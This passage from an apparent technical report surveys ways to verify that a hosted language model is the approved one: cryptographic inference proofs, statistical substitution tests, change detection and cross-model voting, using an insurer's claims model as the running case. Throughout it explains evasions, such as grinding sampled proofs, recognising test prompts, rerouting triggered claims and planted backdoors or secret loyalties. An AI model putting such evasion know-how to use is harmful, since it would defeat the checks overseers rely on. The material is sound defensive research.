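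The random choice of which chunks to check has to come from outside the host. Many proof systems avoid needing a live verifier by deriving this choice from a hash of the commitments. A dishonest host could then fake a chunk, see which chunks the hash selects, and change the fake until the selection misses it. On GPT-2, a small older model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Lim and Yong therefore require the insurer to record one set of commitments per request before it supplies a fresh random number. The insurer should also count a refusal to answer as a failed check, because a host could otherwise avoid detection by not responding when the faked chunk is selected.

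### Four systems from 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic and its academic partners released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model gave a reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents such proofs as a defence against model substitution to cut costs and against attackers who tamper with a model's output. Solberg's Sable covers every generated token of a reply. Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a separate project that proves samples of the model's normal computation instead of using the integer version.

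| System | Largest model with a full set of figures | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to verify | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled Layerwise Proofs | Llama-2-70B | 1,259 s on a CPU server | 4.34 MiB | 46.3 s | 158 of 163 chunks |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens, on one GPU | 134.8 MiB | 19 s | Nothing in the integer version's computation |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion weights, about 17 billion active per token) | About 9 s per 1,024-token request, in batches on one GPU | 18.78 MB | 17 s | By default, every token of the reply but one |
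| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450.2 s on one GPU | 8 MiB | About 10 ms for one type of 8 MiB proof | Up to just under half of the computation and half of the tokens |

Proofs have become much faster to produce. In 2025 Karvonen and colleagues considered them impractical, citing an estimate that an earlier system, zkLLM, would take 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-weight model. That figure was the time for one proof multiplied by the number of tokens, whereas Sable covers a whole reply with one proof. According to Solberg, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per weight and token.

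At public GPU prices, a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. If the insurer's claims were about that long, proving all 10,000 would cost $640 a day and keep 11 GPUs busy. The proofs would take up 1.4 terabytes a day, and a few ordinary CPU cores could check them. An insurer paying out thousands of dollars per claim could afford this.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so each one reveals a little about the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model completely. At 10,000 claims a day, the insurer would reach that number on the second day. Sable is therefore meant for open-weight models, or for an auditor whom the supplier trusts with the weights.

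FlashProve hides the weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the provider takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and that one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. One commitment would last the insurer over four years. Producing the proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as serving the same model normally, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

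According to Solberg, whose own system competes with FlashProve, a FlashProve proof checks a single token by default. If the model decides a claim with one word, "approve" or "reject", the proof covers the whole decision. If the model writes an explanation first, the proof shows only that it would give that decision after that explanation, which a dishonest host could have written. An optional setting checks every token, but to a looser standard. The published tests used 1,024 tokens at a time, about 750 words, and many claims with invoices and an assessor's report would be longer.

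Errors in the software could undermine any of these proofs. FlashProve's designers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments, to verify the protocol's main security properties. Pogorelec notes that the designers don't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe the same system, so people still have to compare them by hand. The repository includes a slow reference verifier written in Lean, which agreed with the fast verifier on every test proof.

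FlashProve-Next is the most attractive design for a commercial provider because the model runs at full speed on its normal software and a separate program produces the proof afterwards. The commitment covers the weights, the hidden system prompt and the sampling rule. The verifier checks random blocks of the computation and allows for rounding in each. In calibration tests on five models, it rejected none of about 1.85 million correctly computed blocks of matrix arithmetic. The security proof that the fast version reveals nothing about the weights is unfinished.

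The system is a poor fit for the insurer, though. If a host uses a cheaper model for a whole reply, nearly every block will be wrong, and random sampling will almost certainly expose it. But with the default thresholds, the system accepts a reply in which just under half of the tokens break the sampling rule. Lowering the threshold to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and the work of checking by about 6.6 times. In a 300-token answer, the one token that changes "reject" to "approve" is 0.3% of the total, well below either threshold. Song says the system does not aim to prevent small changes to the output by a host that runs the full computation.

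### Valid proofs about the wrong weights

Every proof of this kind refers to weights that the provider chose and committed to. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows how a provider could profit from that choice. The provider announces a large model but commits to weights that make much of it do nothing useful. It can then answer customers with a small model that gives identical answers, and still produce valid proofs for the large one on request.

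The cryptography works as intended in this attack, because the committed weights produce those answers. Lim and Yong note that a commitment binds particular weights, "not a marketing name", so customers go wrong only if they take the proof as evidence of the model's name, size or quality.

The insurer faces a simpler version of the same problem, because a bribed employee could commit to the altered copy of the model on the first day, and every rigged decision would then come with a valid proof. The insurer can catch this by checking that the commitment matches the approved weights. With Sable, anyone who has an open model's weights can recompute the commitment and compare it with the host's. Because this check is possible, Gong and colleagues exclude models with public weights and commitments tied to a known reference from their attack.

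For a closed model, someone the insurer trusts has to make that comparison with access to the weights. An independent evaluator could inspect and test the model, recompute the commitment and sign it. Even an evaluator without the weights could demand proofs for the answers it receives during testing. If the insurer's decisions later come with proofs under the same commitment, they came from the model the evaluator tested. These proofs wouldn't establish the model's size, but the insurer cares more about whether its decisions are good.

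### Choosing between recomputation and proof

An insurer with an open-weight model should start with recomputation. This method works with the model as it normally runs, needs only modest equipment, and relies on less new software than a cryptographic proof does. Rerunning a random 1% of outputs is enough to expose a steady attack within a few weeks. The main weakness is delay, because by day 30 the attacker may have collected on 300 rigged claims. Rerunning 5% reduces that to about 60.

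Proofs are better than reruns when the person checking can't have the weights, or when an outsider must be able to verify a particular decision. A claimant who disputes a rejection may not trust a rerun by the insurer, but could have an expert check a proof on an ordinary computer. Instead of requiring a proof for every claim, the insurer could store the inputs and demand proofs for a random 100 claims a day, which would cost about $6.40 with Sable. This would be as likely to catch the attacker as 100 reruns, provided the proofs cover the whole answer and the host serves the integer version.

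Both methods can catch the bribed employee, but not a backdoor that was already in the model when the supplier delivered it. If a garage's invoice contains the trigger phrase, the reference model approves the inflated bill just as the host's copy did, so every token matches. A cryptographic proof of that decision would also be valid, because the approved weights did produce it.

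## Testing a remote model by its answers

Many organisations reach their model only through an API, which takes in text and returns text. If the provider offers no attestation, shared seed or proof, the insurer has to judge the model from its answers, which sometimes come with token probabilities. It can use them to check whether an endpoint (one model as served by one provider) runs the model it is named after, and whether that model has changed since last week. Either check can cost less than a dollar. The best tests usually detect a provider that answers a tenth of its requests with a cheaper model, but they almost never detect an attacker who reroutes one claim in a thousand.

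### Comparing two sets of answers

Because a model's wording is partly random, an auditor has to compare whole sets of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent each of 25 prompts about ten times to an endpoint and about ten times to a reference model. They measured the similarity *k* of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both had the same token. Then they calculated

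MMD = (average *k* within the endpoint's answers) + (average *k* within the reference answers) − 2 × (average *k* between the two sets).

This quantity, the maximum mean discrepancy, is close to zero if both sets come from the same model at the same settings. It rises when answers within each set resemble each other more than they resemble answers in the other set. To check whether a value could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the discrepancy each time.

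With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against copies that the researchers had quantized or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the text as machine-made). Its power was 100% for pairs of entirely different models, except for pairs within the Llama family, where it was about 75%. It also had more than a 50% chance of detecting a model fine-tuned on code, even though the prompts came from Wikipedia.

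In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. One endpoint's answers differed from those of the published weights about as much as the answers of a different company's model did. The test can't identify the cause, which might be quantization, a watermark or a mistake in the settings.

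Sending the same prompt ten times is unusual behaviour, and a provider could notice it. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that sends each prompt only once and works with ordinary user prompts. The auditor generates many more answers to the same prompt, such as 100, on a reference model, and scores them all. The score uses each token's rank in the reference model's list of likely next tokens, where 1 is the most likely, and averages the logarithms of those ranks. The endpoint's answer then gets a position among the *m* reference answers:

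*r* = (number of reference answers with a lower score) / *m*,

with ties broken at random. If the endpoint runs the reference model, *r* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One answer at 0.97 means nothing, but if half of 100 answers lie above 0.9, something has changed. The auditor sorts the *n* positions from lowest to highest and measures how unevenly they are spread with the Cramér–von Mises statistic,

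ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σᵢ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎]².

With the same number of requests, this test had more statistical power than the MMD test to detect quantized models, fine-tuned models, full replacements and models with a hidden system prompt that loosened their restrictions.

Zhu and colleagues also describe a dishonest provider mathematically. The probability of answer *y* to prompt *x* is

*P*(*y* | *x*) = (1 − *q*(*x*))·*P*ᵣₑ𝒻(*y* | *x*) + *q*(*x*)·*P*ₐₗₜ(*y* | *x*),

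where *P*ᵣₑ𝒻 describes the named model, *P*ₐₗₜ the substitute, and *q*(*x*) is the chance that the provider sends prompt *x* to the substitute. A provider that wants to save money might set *q* to 0.1 for every prompt. The bribed employee at the insurer's hosting company would set it to 1 for claims from certain garages and 0 for everything else.

### Why honest settings look like substitution

Both tests assume that the auditor knows how the provider runs the model. Honest providers choose their own temperature, exclude unlikely tokens, discourage repetition or add a system prompt, usually without documenting it. Each of these choices changes the answers. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) report in *API-TAIL* that the developer of one model they studied penalizes repeated tokens on its own endpoint. An auditor who ran the same weights without that penalty could wrongly conclude that the developer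 was substituting another model.

The auditor can avoid such false alarms by raising the threshold until every legitimate configuration passes, but that reduces the test's power. Mei and colleagues did this for both older tests, using a pool of 16 to 18 configurations. With 200 requests, neither test had measurable power against a provider that replaced 10% of its answers. When they ran the MMD test with ten answers per prompt, which is closer to its original design, it still had zero power against the two substitutes they tested, even when the provider replaced 25% of its answers.

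These zeros are consistent with the earlier figure of 77.4%, because Gao and colleagues measured the test against a provider that replaced every answer and used known settings, whereas here the provider replaced only some answers and the settings were unknown. Mei and colleagues were comparing adapted versions of the older tests with a rival of their own, which is a reason for some caution about the exact zeros. But some loss of power is unavoidable, because a threshold loose enough to pass every honest setting also passes any substitution that changes the answers no more than those settings do.

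### API-TAIL

API-TAIL, the test that Mei and colleagues proposed, distinguishes an endpoint with unusual settings from one where the provider replaces some of the named model's answers. An unusual setting tends to shift all the answers together. If the provider replaces one answer in ten, most answers are unaffected, but a few are very unlike what the named model would write. The tester needs the named model's weights but only text from the endpoint.

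The auditor feeds each prompt and answer through a reference model, which gives the probability of every possible token at each position. The surprisal *s*ₜ of the token at position *t* is minus the logarithm of its probability, so an unlikely token has a high surprisal. From the same probabilities, the auditor calculates the surprisal to expect at that position, *H*ₜ, and its variance, σₜ². All three depend on the temperature *T*. The score for a whole answer is

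*z*(*T*) = Σₜ [*s*ₜ(*T*) − *H*ₜ(*T*)] / √(Σₜ σₜ²(*T*)).

Suppose an answer has an expected total surprisal of 20, with a standard deviation of 5. If the actual total is 38, the score is (38 − 20)/5 = 3.6, which would be very unusual for the named model.

The auditor doesn't know the provider's temperature, so the next step estimates one for the whole batch. It tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero:

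*T̂* = the *T* that minimises |Σᵣ *z*ᵣ(*T*)|,

where *r* runs over the answers. This removes most of the shift that honest settings cause. The auditor then counts the answers that still look very unusual,

*K* = number of answers with *z*ᵣ(*T̂*) > 3,

and raises an alarm if *K* exceeds a threshold τ. To set τ, the auditor simulates many honest audits under each legitimate configuration *c* and takes the largest 95th percentile of *K*:

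τ = max over *c* of *q*₀.₉₅(*K* | *c*).

With 200 answers, the threshold was between 5 and 8. If the scores were exactly normally distributed, an average of only about 0.3 of the 200 scores would exceed 3, so most of the allowance is for honest providers with unusual settings.

In October 2026 Mei and colleagues reported tests on 26 honest endpoints, each serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. The tests used short answers of up to 30 tokens at a fixed temperature, and longer ones of up to 400 tokens at the provider's default settings. The false-alarm rate was at most 0.069 on every endpoint. The table shows how often the test detects a provider that replaces 10% of its answers when the auditor sends 200 requests.

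| Named model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from the developer's own platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model in the same family | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
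| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a related model | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The test detects models from other families well, but is much less effective against the previous release of the same model. Doubling the number of requests to 400 raised the power in the first row to 0.62 and 0.93. The extra requests didn't help with long answers from the developer's own copy of Qwen3.6-27B, where power never exceeded 0.07, even when the provider replaced a quarter of the answers. The same release from another provider was fairly easy to detect, so a substitute's settings can affect detection as much as its identity does.

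The false-alarm figure also depends on which endpoints are counted and which configurations are in the pool. Mei and colleagues left ten endpoints out of the 26 because they used very coarse four-bit weights, added their own system prompt or ignored the requested temperature. On long answers, the test flagged the five four-bit Gemma endpoints in 2% to 53% of audits. It flagged a Qwen endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Whether these count as false alarms depends on what the buyer was promised. The pool also has to be realistic. Removing the repetition penalties from it raised the false-alarm rate on the Qwen developer's own endpoint to 26.9%.

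The power figures come from simulated mixtures. The substitutes' answers came from real endpoints, but the researchers generated the honest 90% themselves at default settings. A dishonest provider that used unusual settings might be harder or easier to catch. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

### Fingerprints and the audit of shadow APIs

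An insurer that buys a closed model can't run a reference copy, so it can't use API-TAIL or the rank test. It can still compare an endpoint with the developer's official one, or use a fingerprinting tool such as LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of questions, compares the answers with a database of known models and reports the closest match.

Zhang and colleagues used both approaches on shadow APIs. These are resellers that offer closed models in places where the developers don't sell them, and the resellers don't document where their answers come from. The researchers found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers, 116 of which were peer-reviewed. They then tested eight models at each of three services, 24 endpoints in all. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed the fingerprint test, each matching a different model from the one on sale. Another three matched the right model, but their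 answers were unusually far from the official ones.

The largest drop in quality occurred on endpoints that passed the fingerprint test. Through Google's official API, Gemini-2.5-flash correctly answered 83.82% of the medical exam questions in MedQA. The endpoints of all three resellers scored about 37%, even though their fingerprints matched Gemini-2.5-flash. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have served the real model with its reasoning turned off or cut short to save money. For a company using the model to make diagnoses, this could do as much harm as a substitute model.

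At two resellers, the fingerprint of an endpoint sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, but the endpoint's score on a hard mathematics competition was only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 score. A model as small as GLM-4-9B should have done far worse. Fingerprinting can only identify the nearest model in its database, so perhaps something else was answering.

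According to Zhang and colleagues, a difference in accuracy, speed or wording shows that an endpoint doesn't reproduce the official one, but not why. They describe the evidence as consistent with substitution only where the fingerprint matches a specific other model, and even then they say it "supports but does not prove" which model answered. They use the term "deceptive model claim" for a mismatch between the advertised name and the fingerprint, without inferring that the operator meant to deceive. Passing the test is even weaker evidence, because a close enough imitation could pass and the reseller could change models the next day.

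The tests' error rates were estimated on six purpose-built endpoints with known models behind them, three of them honest. LLMmap wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed substitutes 5% of the time. For the MMD test, the rates were about 5% and 19%. These rates apply to obvious swaps, such as GPT-5 for GLM-4-9B. Zhu and colleagues point out that fingerprints are designed to stay the same when someone fine-tunes a model. Fingerprinting is therefore a poor way to detect an altered copy of the insurer's own model, which would probably have the same fingerprint as the original.

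### Has the model changed since last week?

To detect a change, the insurer can compare an endpoint's current answers with its past ones. This works for closed models, and the provider's ordinary settings matter much less because they affect both sets of answers.

Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each position. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use them in a very cheap test. The auditor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token back and records the log probabilities. They vary slightly from request to request because of rounding, so the auditor repeats the request several times and averages each token's value. If *ā*ᵢ is the average for token *i* in the first period, *b̄*ᵢ is the average in the second and *n* is the number of tokens, the test statistic is

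*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*ā*ᵢ − *b̄*ᵢ|.

Shuffling the records between the two periods shows how large *S* could be by chance.

A one-letter prompt is enough because fine-tuning or quantizing a model usually changes nearly all of its weights, and so its response to almost any input. The researchers made 290 altered versions of five small models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding random noise. Log-probability tracking separated altered from unaltered models with an average AUC of 0.915, against 0.670 for the MMD test. It also detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1 prices, checking every hour for a year would cost 14 cents, compared with $146 for the MMD test.

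Fine-tuning with LoRA, an adapter technique that a contractor might well use, was harder to detect. In one model, 256 LoRA steps changed the weights about as much as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. Someone planting a backdoor would probably need hundreds of steps or more, so the change might still be detectable, but the benchmark didn't include any backdoors.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. That is about 0.86 per endpoint per year, so the insurer could expect roughly one alarm a year from each endpoint. Thirty-four of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, whose users might assume that nothing would change. The researchers couldn't confirm any of the 37. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one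 of those said it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish tampering from a new GPU or a software update.

It also works only where the provider returns log probabilities, which 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, did. For the rest, the same group developed a test that needs only text. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for border inputs, prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. If only two tokens are in contention and their logits differ by Δ, the probability of the higher one is

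*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/*T*)).

Suppose the tokens start out tied and a small change to the model makes Δ equal to 0.05. At a temperature of 1, *p* rises from 50% to only 51%, and an auditor would need thousands of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, *p* rises to 99%, and a few samples are enough. When one token starts well ahead, a higher temperature works better, because at low temperature the model gives the same answer before and after a small change.

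The auditor first sends the endpoint many short prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature, and keeps those that produce more than one first token. The auditor then chooses some of these prompts, usually five, as border inputs and records 50 answers to each. A later check needs only three answers to each, or 15 requests. If a prompt that used to produce two first tokens now always produces the same one, the model has probably changed.

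Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but limited numerical precision and varying server load make them common enough in practice. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In laboratory tests, the method reached an average AUC of 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks, and 0.87 when detecting a single step of fine-tuning. The MMD test cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One of them is recorded in the public changelog of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion weights.

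These tests cost so little that the insurer has no good reason to skip them. It should send at least some of the test prompts through the whole decision system, including its own system prompt and software. If the contractor added a sentence about certain garages to the system prompt, that sentence would probably shift the model's probabilities on every request sent this way, but prompts sent straight to the provider would miss it.

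### Providers that recognise test queries

A provider that recognises test prompts can answer them with the approved model and pass all of these tests. Prompts such as the letter "x" or a well-known set of exam questions are easy to recognise. A provider could also save the probabilities it used to return for a short prompt and keep returning them after changing the model. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge these evasions but argue that they could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. The argument about reputation is reasonable for a company but weak for a bribed employee who expects to leave within a year.

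*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of detecting model substitution and concludes that software-only methods are "fundamentally unreliable". Cai and colleagues found that tests on text need many queries and miss subtle substitutions, and that tests based on log probabilities fail because of the normal variation in those probabilities. They recommend trusted execution environments instead.

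Later results weaken part of that conclusion. Log-probability tracking reduces the effect of the variation by averaging repeated requests and comparing an endpoint's results with its own earlier ones, and API-TAIL detects many partial substitutions with 200 requests. But neither result shows that the tests work against a provider that recognises them. The hardware alternative is also weakest against a server's owner, who may be the provider.

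To make its tests harder to recognise, the insurer should build the prompts from old claims, with new names and dates, and send them at random times through the same software as real claims. The rank test and API-TAIL can use ordinary user prompts, which don't stand out on a public endpoint. But every real request on the insurer's own account is a repair claim, so a question about French history would be conspicuous there.

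### One claim in a thousand

Suppose the provider can't recognise the tests, and a random 0.1% of requests go to an altered copy of the model. The chance that 200 test prompts all miss it is

0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 82%.

The insurer would need about 700 prompts for an even chance of reaching the altered copy once, and about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

Reaching the altered copy once isn't enough to raise an alarm. API-TAIL requires at least six to nine very unusual answers out of 200, depending on the model and the type of answer, and on average only 0.2 of the 200 would come from the altered copy. Larger batches don't help, because the number of unusual answers the test allows grows with the batch. An allowance of 5 to 8 per 200 implies that some honest configuration produces unusual answers about 1% to 2% of the time, so an extra 0.1% fits easily within it, however many requests the insurer sends.

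If the provider disclosed its exact settings, the insurer could use a tighter threshold. Under ideal conditions, about 0.135% of honest answers would score above 3, and the insurer would need roughly 12,000 test prompts for the altered answers to stand out by three standard deviations. That is more than a day's claims, and it assumes that every altered answer is very unusual under the reference model. An altered copy of the same model would probably produce answers much like the original's, and the previous release of Qwen was already the hardest substitute to detect.

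The real attacker also doesn't choose requests at random. If the employee reroutes only claims from certain garages, test claims that name other garages will never reach the altered copy. The insurer could send test claims under every garage's name and compare the decisions, as in the search for a secret loyalty. This works only if the employee's rule depends only on the garage's name.

Change detection has the same weakness. If the host keeps the approved model running and sends only a few claims to another model, the letter "x" always goes to the approved model, whose probabilities haven't changed. If the host instead replaced the model for everyone, sending "x" would probably reveal that the weights had changed, even if the new copy misbehaved only on those garages' claims.

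A backdoor with an unknown trigger is even harder to find this way. About one in a thousand real claims contains the trigger, but the insurer's own test prompts may never contain it. Comparing an endpoint's current outputs with its past ones doesn't help if the backdoor was there from the start. A backdoor added later in the chat template can be just as hard to detect, because the log probabilities and the outputs on border inputs need not change until the trigger appears.

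## Comparing decisions across several models

In a cross-check, models from different developers decide the same claims, and a program flags the claims on which they disagree. The check runs on the insurer's real claims rather than test prompts, so it can include the few that an attacker reroutes. It can also detect a backdoor that was in the model when the insurer approved it, because another developer's model probably lacks that backdoor. However, tampering can be hard to find among the flagged claims, because uncompromised models disagree far more often than an attacker needs to tamper.

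### Why the models should come from different developers

Dave Banerjee's May 2026 essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* argues that secret loyalties are uncorrelated across AI companies, because someone has to plant them and one group is unlikely to infiltrate every leading developer. A government that suspected one company's model could therefore give the same problem to Claude, Gemini and GPT and have them check each other's work. If one had a secret loyalty, the other two should flag the discrepancies.

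Banerjee contrasts this with misalignment, in which a model acquires unwanted goals that nobody planted. If one company finds misalignment hard to prevent, the others probably will too, so their models may fail together. Banerjee adds that cross-checking would not protect against a planted loyalty if one actor compromised every company, or if one company got so far ahead that no comparable model existed. Banerjee thinks the second situation is more likely than not, and calls the method "probably not a silver bullet", though still worth having.

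The second exception matters little to the insurer, which doesn't need the world's best model to assess a dented door. The first matters more, because the argument works well for a bribed insider at one company but less well for poisoned text on the public web, which several developers may collect. Choosing different developers also won't help if the same hosting company runs both models, since one bribed employee there could alter both. And the argument shows only that a discrepancy should exist, so someone still has to find it among the ordinary disagreements between the models.

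### Setting up the comparison

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose running several independent models in parallel and comparing their outputs. They cite the Space Shuttle, whose four main flight computers ran in step and voted off any that disagreed. The insurer could set up its own version in five steps:

1. Choose at least one other model, from a different developer and on a different host.
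2. Give every model the same documents and instructions, without the others' answers.
3. Reduce each answer to a form that a program can compare.
4. Write down what counts as a mismatch.
5. Decide what happens to a claim after a mismatch.

A model that reads another's explanation may go along with it, and an altered model could write an explanation designed to persuade. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) compared two ways of using a second model to detect ordinary mistakes rather than tampering. The second model either answered the question itself or read the first model's answer while the researchers measured the probability it assigned to the words. On school mathematics problems, independent answers separated right from wrong with an average AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.62 for reading. The two methods did about equally well on multiple-choice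 knowledge questions. Reading takes less computation because the second model doesn't have to write anything.

For the third step, the insurer could reduce each answer to "approve" or "reject" and an amount, with a tolerance for differences between amounts. *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test of six models on 3,780 synthetic insurance claims, accepts an amount within one currency unit or 0.01% of the reference figure, whichever is larger. That suits a benchmark with exact answers, but two uncompromised models estimating labour costs would constantly differ by more. A 5% tolerance would produce fewer mismatches, but the attacker could add 4% to every bill without causing one.

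The models' reasons are a poor basis for comparison. In *InsClaimBench*, models reached the correct final decision but misjudged at least one underlying rule in 48% to 67% of claims, depending on the model. Comparing every such judgement could therefore flag a large share of ordinary claims.

The insurer should define what counts as a mismatch before the first comparison and keep that definition unchanged. Otherwise a dishonest employee could loosen the tolerance to explain away a mismatch, and every change would also shift the normal number of mismatches.

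After a mismatch, the insurer can block payment until someone resolves the mismatch, have a person review the claim without stopping payment, or only count the mismatch. Blocking would hold up about 400 honest claims a day. If a review takes ten minutes, reviewing 410 claims takes about 68 hours, or a day's work for nine people. Counting takes almost no work, but it doesn't stop any payments.

### One checker, a majority or unanimity

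The table compares four designs for the insurer. It assumes that the first model is wrong on 2% of ordinary claims, the rate the auditors find, and that the other models have about the same error rate. It also assumes that the models' errors are independent and that the other models reject all 10 of the attacker's bills.

| Design | Extra model runs a day | Ordinary claims sent to a person | Delay | Effect on the 10 altered claims |
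|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker on every claim | 10,000 | 400 | A wait for review on 4% of claims | A person sees all 10 |
| Majority of three, with no human review | 20,000 | None | The time the slowest model takes | The other two models outvote all 10 |
| Unanimity of three | 20,000 | About 600 | A wait for review on 6% of claims | A person sees all 10 |
| One checker on a random 5% | 500 | 20 | A wait for review on 0.2% of claims | A person sees one every two days |

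Real models share too many mistakes for majority voting to cut the insurer's wrong decisions from 200 a day to about a dozen, as it would if their errors were independent. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) found that a majority vote of three models beat the best of the three in 10% of 4,060 combinations on one knowledge test, and in 0.6% of combinations on a harder reading test. But the insurer mainly wants to outvote an altered model, and a majority can do that even if it makes no fewer ordinary errors than the best model alone.

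deVadoss and Artzt call for 3*f* + 1 models to tolerate *f* faulty ones, which means four models to tolerate one. That rule comes from systems whose members agree by exchanging messages, so a faulty member can send different answers to different colleagues. If one trusted program collects all the answers, three models are enough to outvote one. The proposal also includes isolating any model that the others outvote too often. This wouldn't expose the insurer's attacker, because the share of claims on which the other two outvote the first model would rise only from 1.96% to 2.06%.

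Requiring every model to agree reduces wrong approvals but sends more good cases to people. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested every possible jury of one to six models on 492 database queries written by AI, accepting a query only if every model in the jury judged it correct. Some models judging alone accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Juries of four or five accepted few wrong queries but rejected more correct ones. Results varied a good deal among juries of the same size, so the insurer should test the combination it plans to use.

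*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) shows the trade-off more clearly, using four models from different families. On olympiad mathematics, the panel was right 73% of the time when it had to answer every problem. All four models agreed on 53% of the problems and were right on 92.5% of those. Requiring only three to agree covered 72% of the problems, at 89% accuracy. The insurer might reasonably require unanimity for its largest payments and use a single checker for the rest.

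Requiring unanimous approval prevents a compromised model from getting an inflated bill paid alone, but it also lets that model block any legitimate bill. An attacker could use this to ruin a rival garage. A single objection should therefore send the claim to a person instead of rejecting it automatically. Paying whenever any model approves would let all 10 of the insurer's altered claims through.

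### Ten altered claims among 410 mismatches

With a single checker, the attack raises the insurer's daily mismatches from 400 to 9,990 × 0.04 + 10, or about 410. Of the mismatches that people review, 10 in 410, or 2.4%, are the attacker's. The daily count has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 19.6, so the increase of 9.6 is about half a standard deviation. Over *n* days the excess grows in proportion to *n*, while the standard deviation grows only with √*n*. The expected excess reaches three standard deviations after

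*n* = (3 × 19.6 / 9.6)² ≈ 38 days.

By day 38 the attacker has collected on 380 claims, and the insurer still has only about a 50% chance of seeing an excess that large, because the actual count is as likely to fall below its expected value as above it. If the second model rejects only eight of the 10 bills, the wait grows to about 60 days.

The 38-day estimate also holds only if the insurer knows the normal rate exactly and that rate stays fixed. A software update or a season of hail damage that raised ordinary disagreement from 4% to 4.1% would add 10 mismatches a day, as many as the attack does. If the insurer has to estimate the normal rate from an earlier period of the same length, it needs about 75 days of data from before the attack and 75 days from after it starts.

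Even a 4% disagreement rate may be optimistic. The six models in *InsClaimBench* made the right payout decision on 74% to 80% of claims. If the two most accurate models made errors independently, they would disagree on about 32% of claims, and on fewer if they tended to make the same mistakes. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) measured disagreement directly, using medical cases with incomplete evidence. Models had to decide, ask for more information or defer, and pairs of models disagreed on 33.5% to 61.5% of cases. Both studies used difficult cases, and models should disagree less on routine repair claims. But at a rate of 33.5%, the insurer would need about 450 days instead of 38, so it should measure the rate on its own past claims before relying on the count.

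A third model helps filter out mismatches caused by the second model's errors. Under the same assumptions as before, about half of the 400 ordinary mismatches are the first model's errors and half are the second's. When the second model is wrong, the third usually agrees with the first. That leaves about 196 ordinary claims a day on which both other models disagree with the first, plus the attacker's 10.

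Ranking mismatches by what is at stake can help more. Suppose the insurer reviews only the largest mismatched bills, and these include a tenth of the ordinary mismatches and eight of the attacker's 10 bills.

| What the insurer counts | Ordinary claims a day | Altered claims a day | Altered share | Days to a three-sigma excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mismatches with a second model | 400 | 10 | 2.4% | 38 |
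| Claims on which two other models disagree with the first | 196 | 10 | 4.9% | 18 |
| Costliest tenth of mismatches with a second model | 40 | 8 | 17% | 6 |
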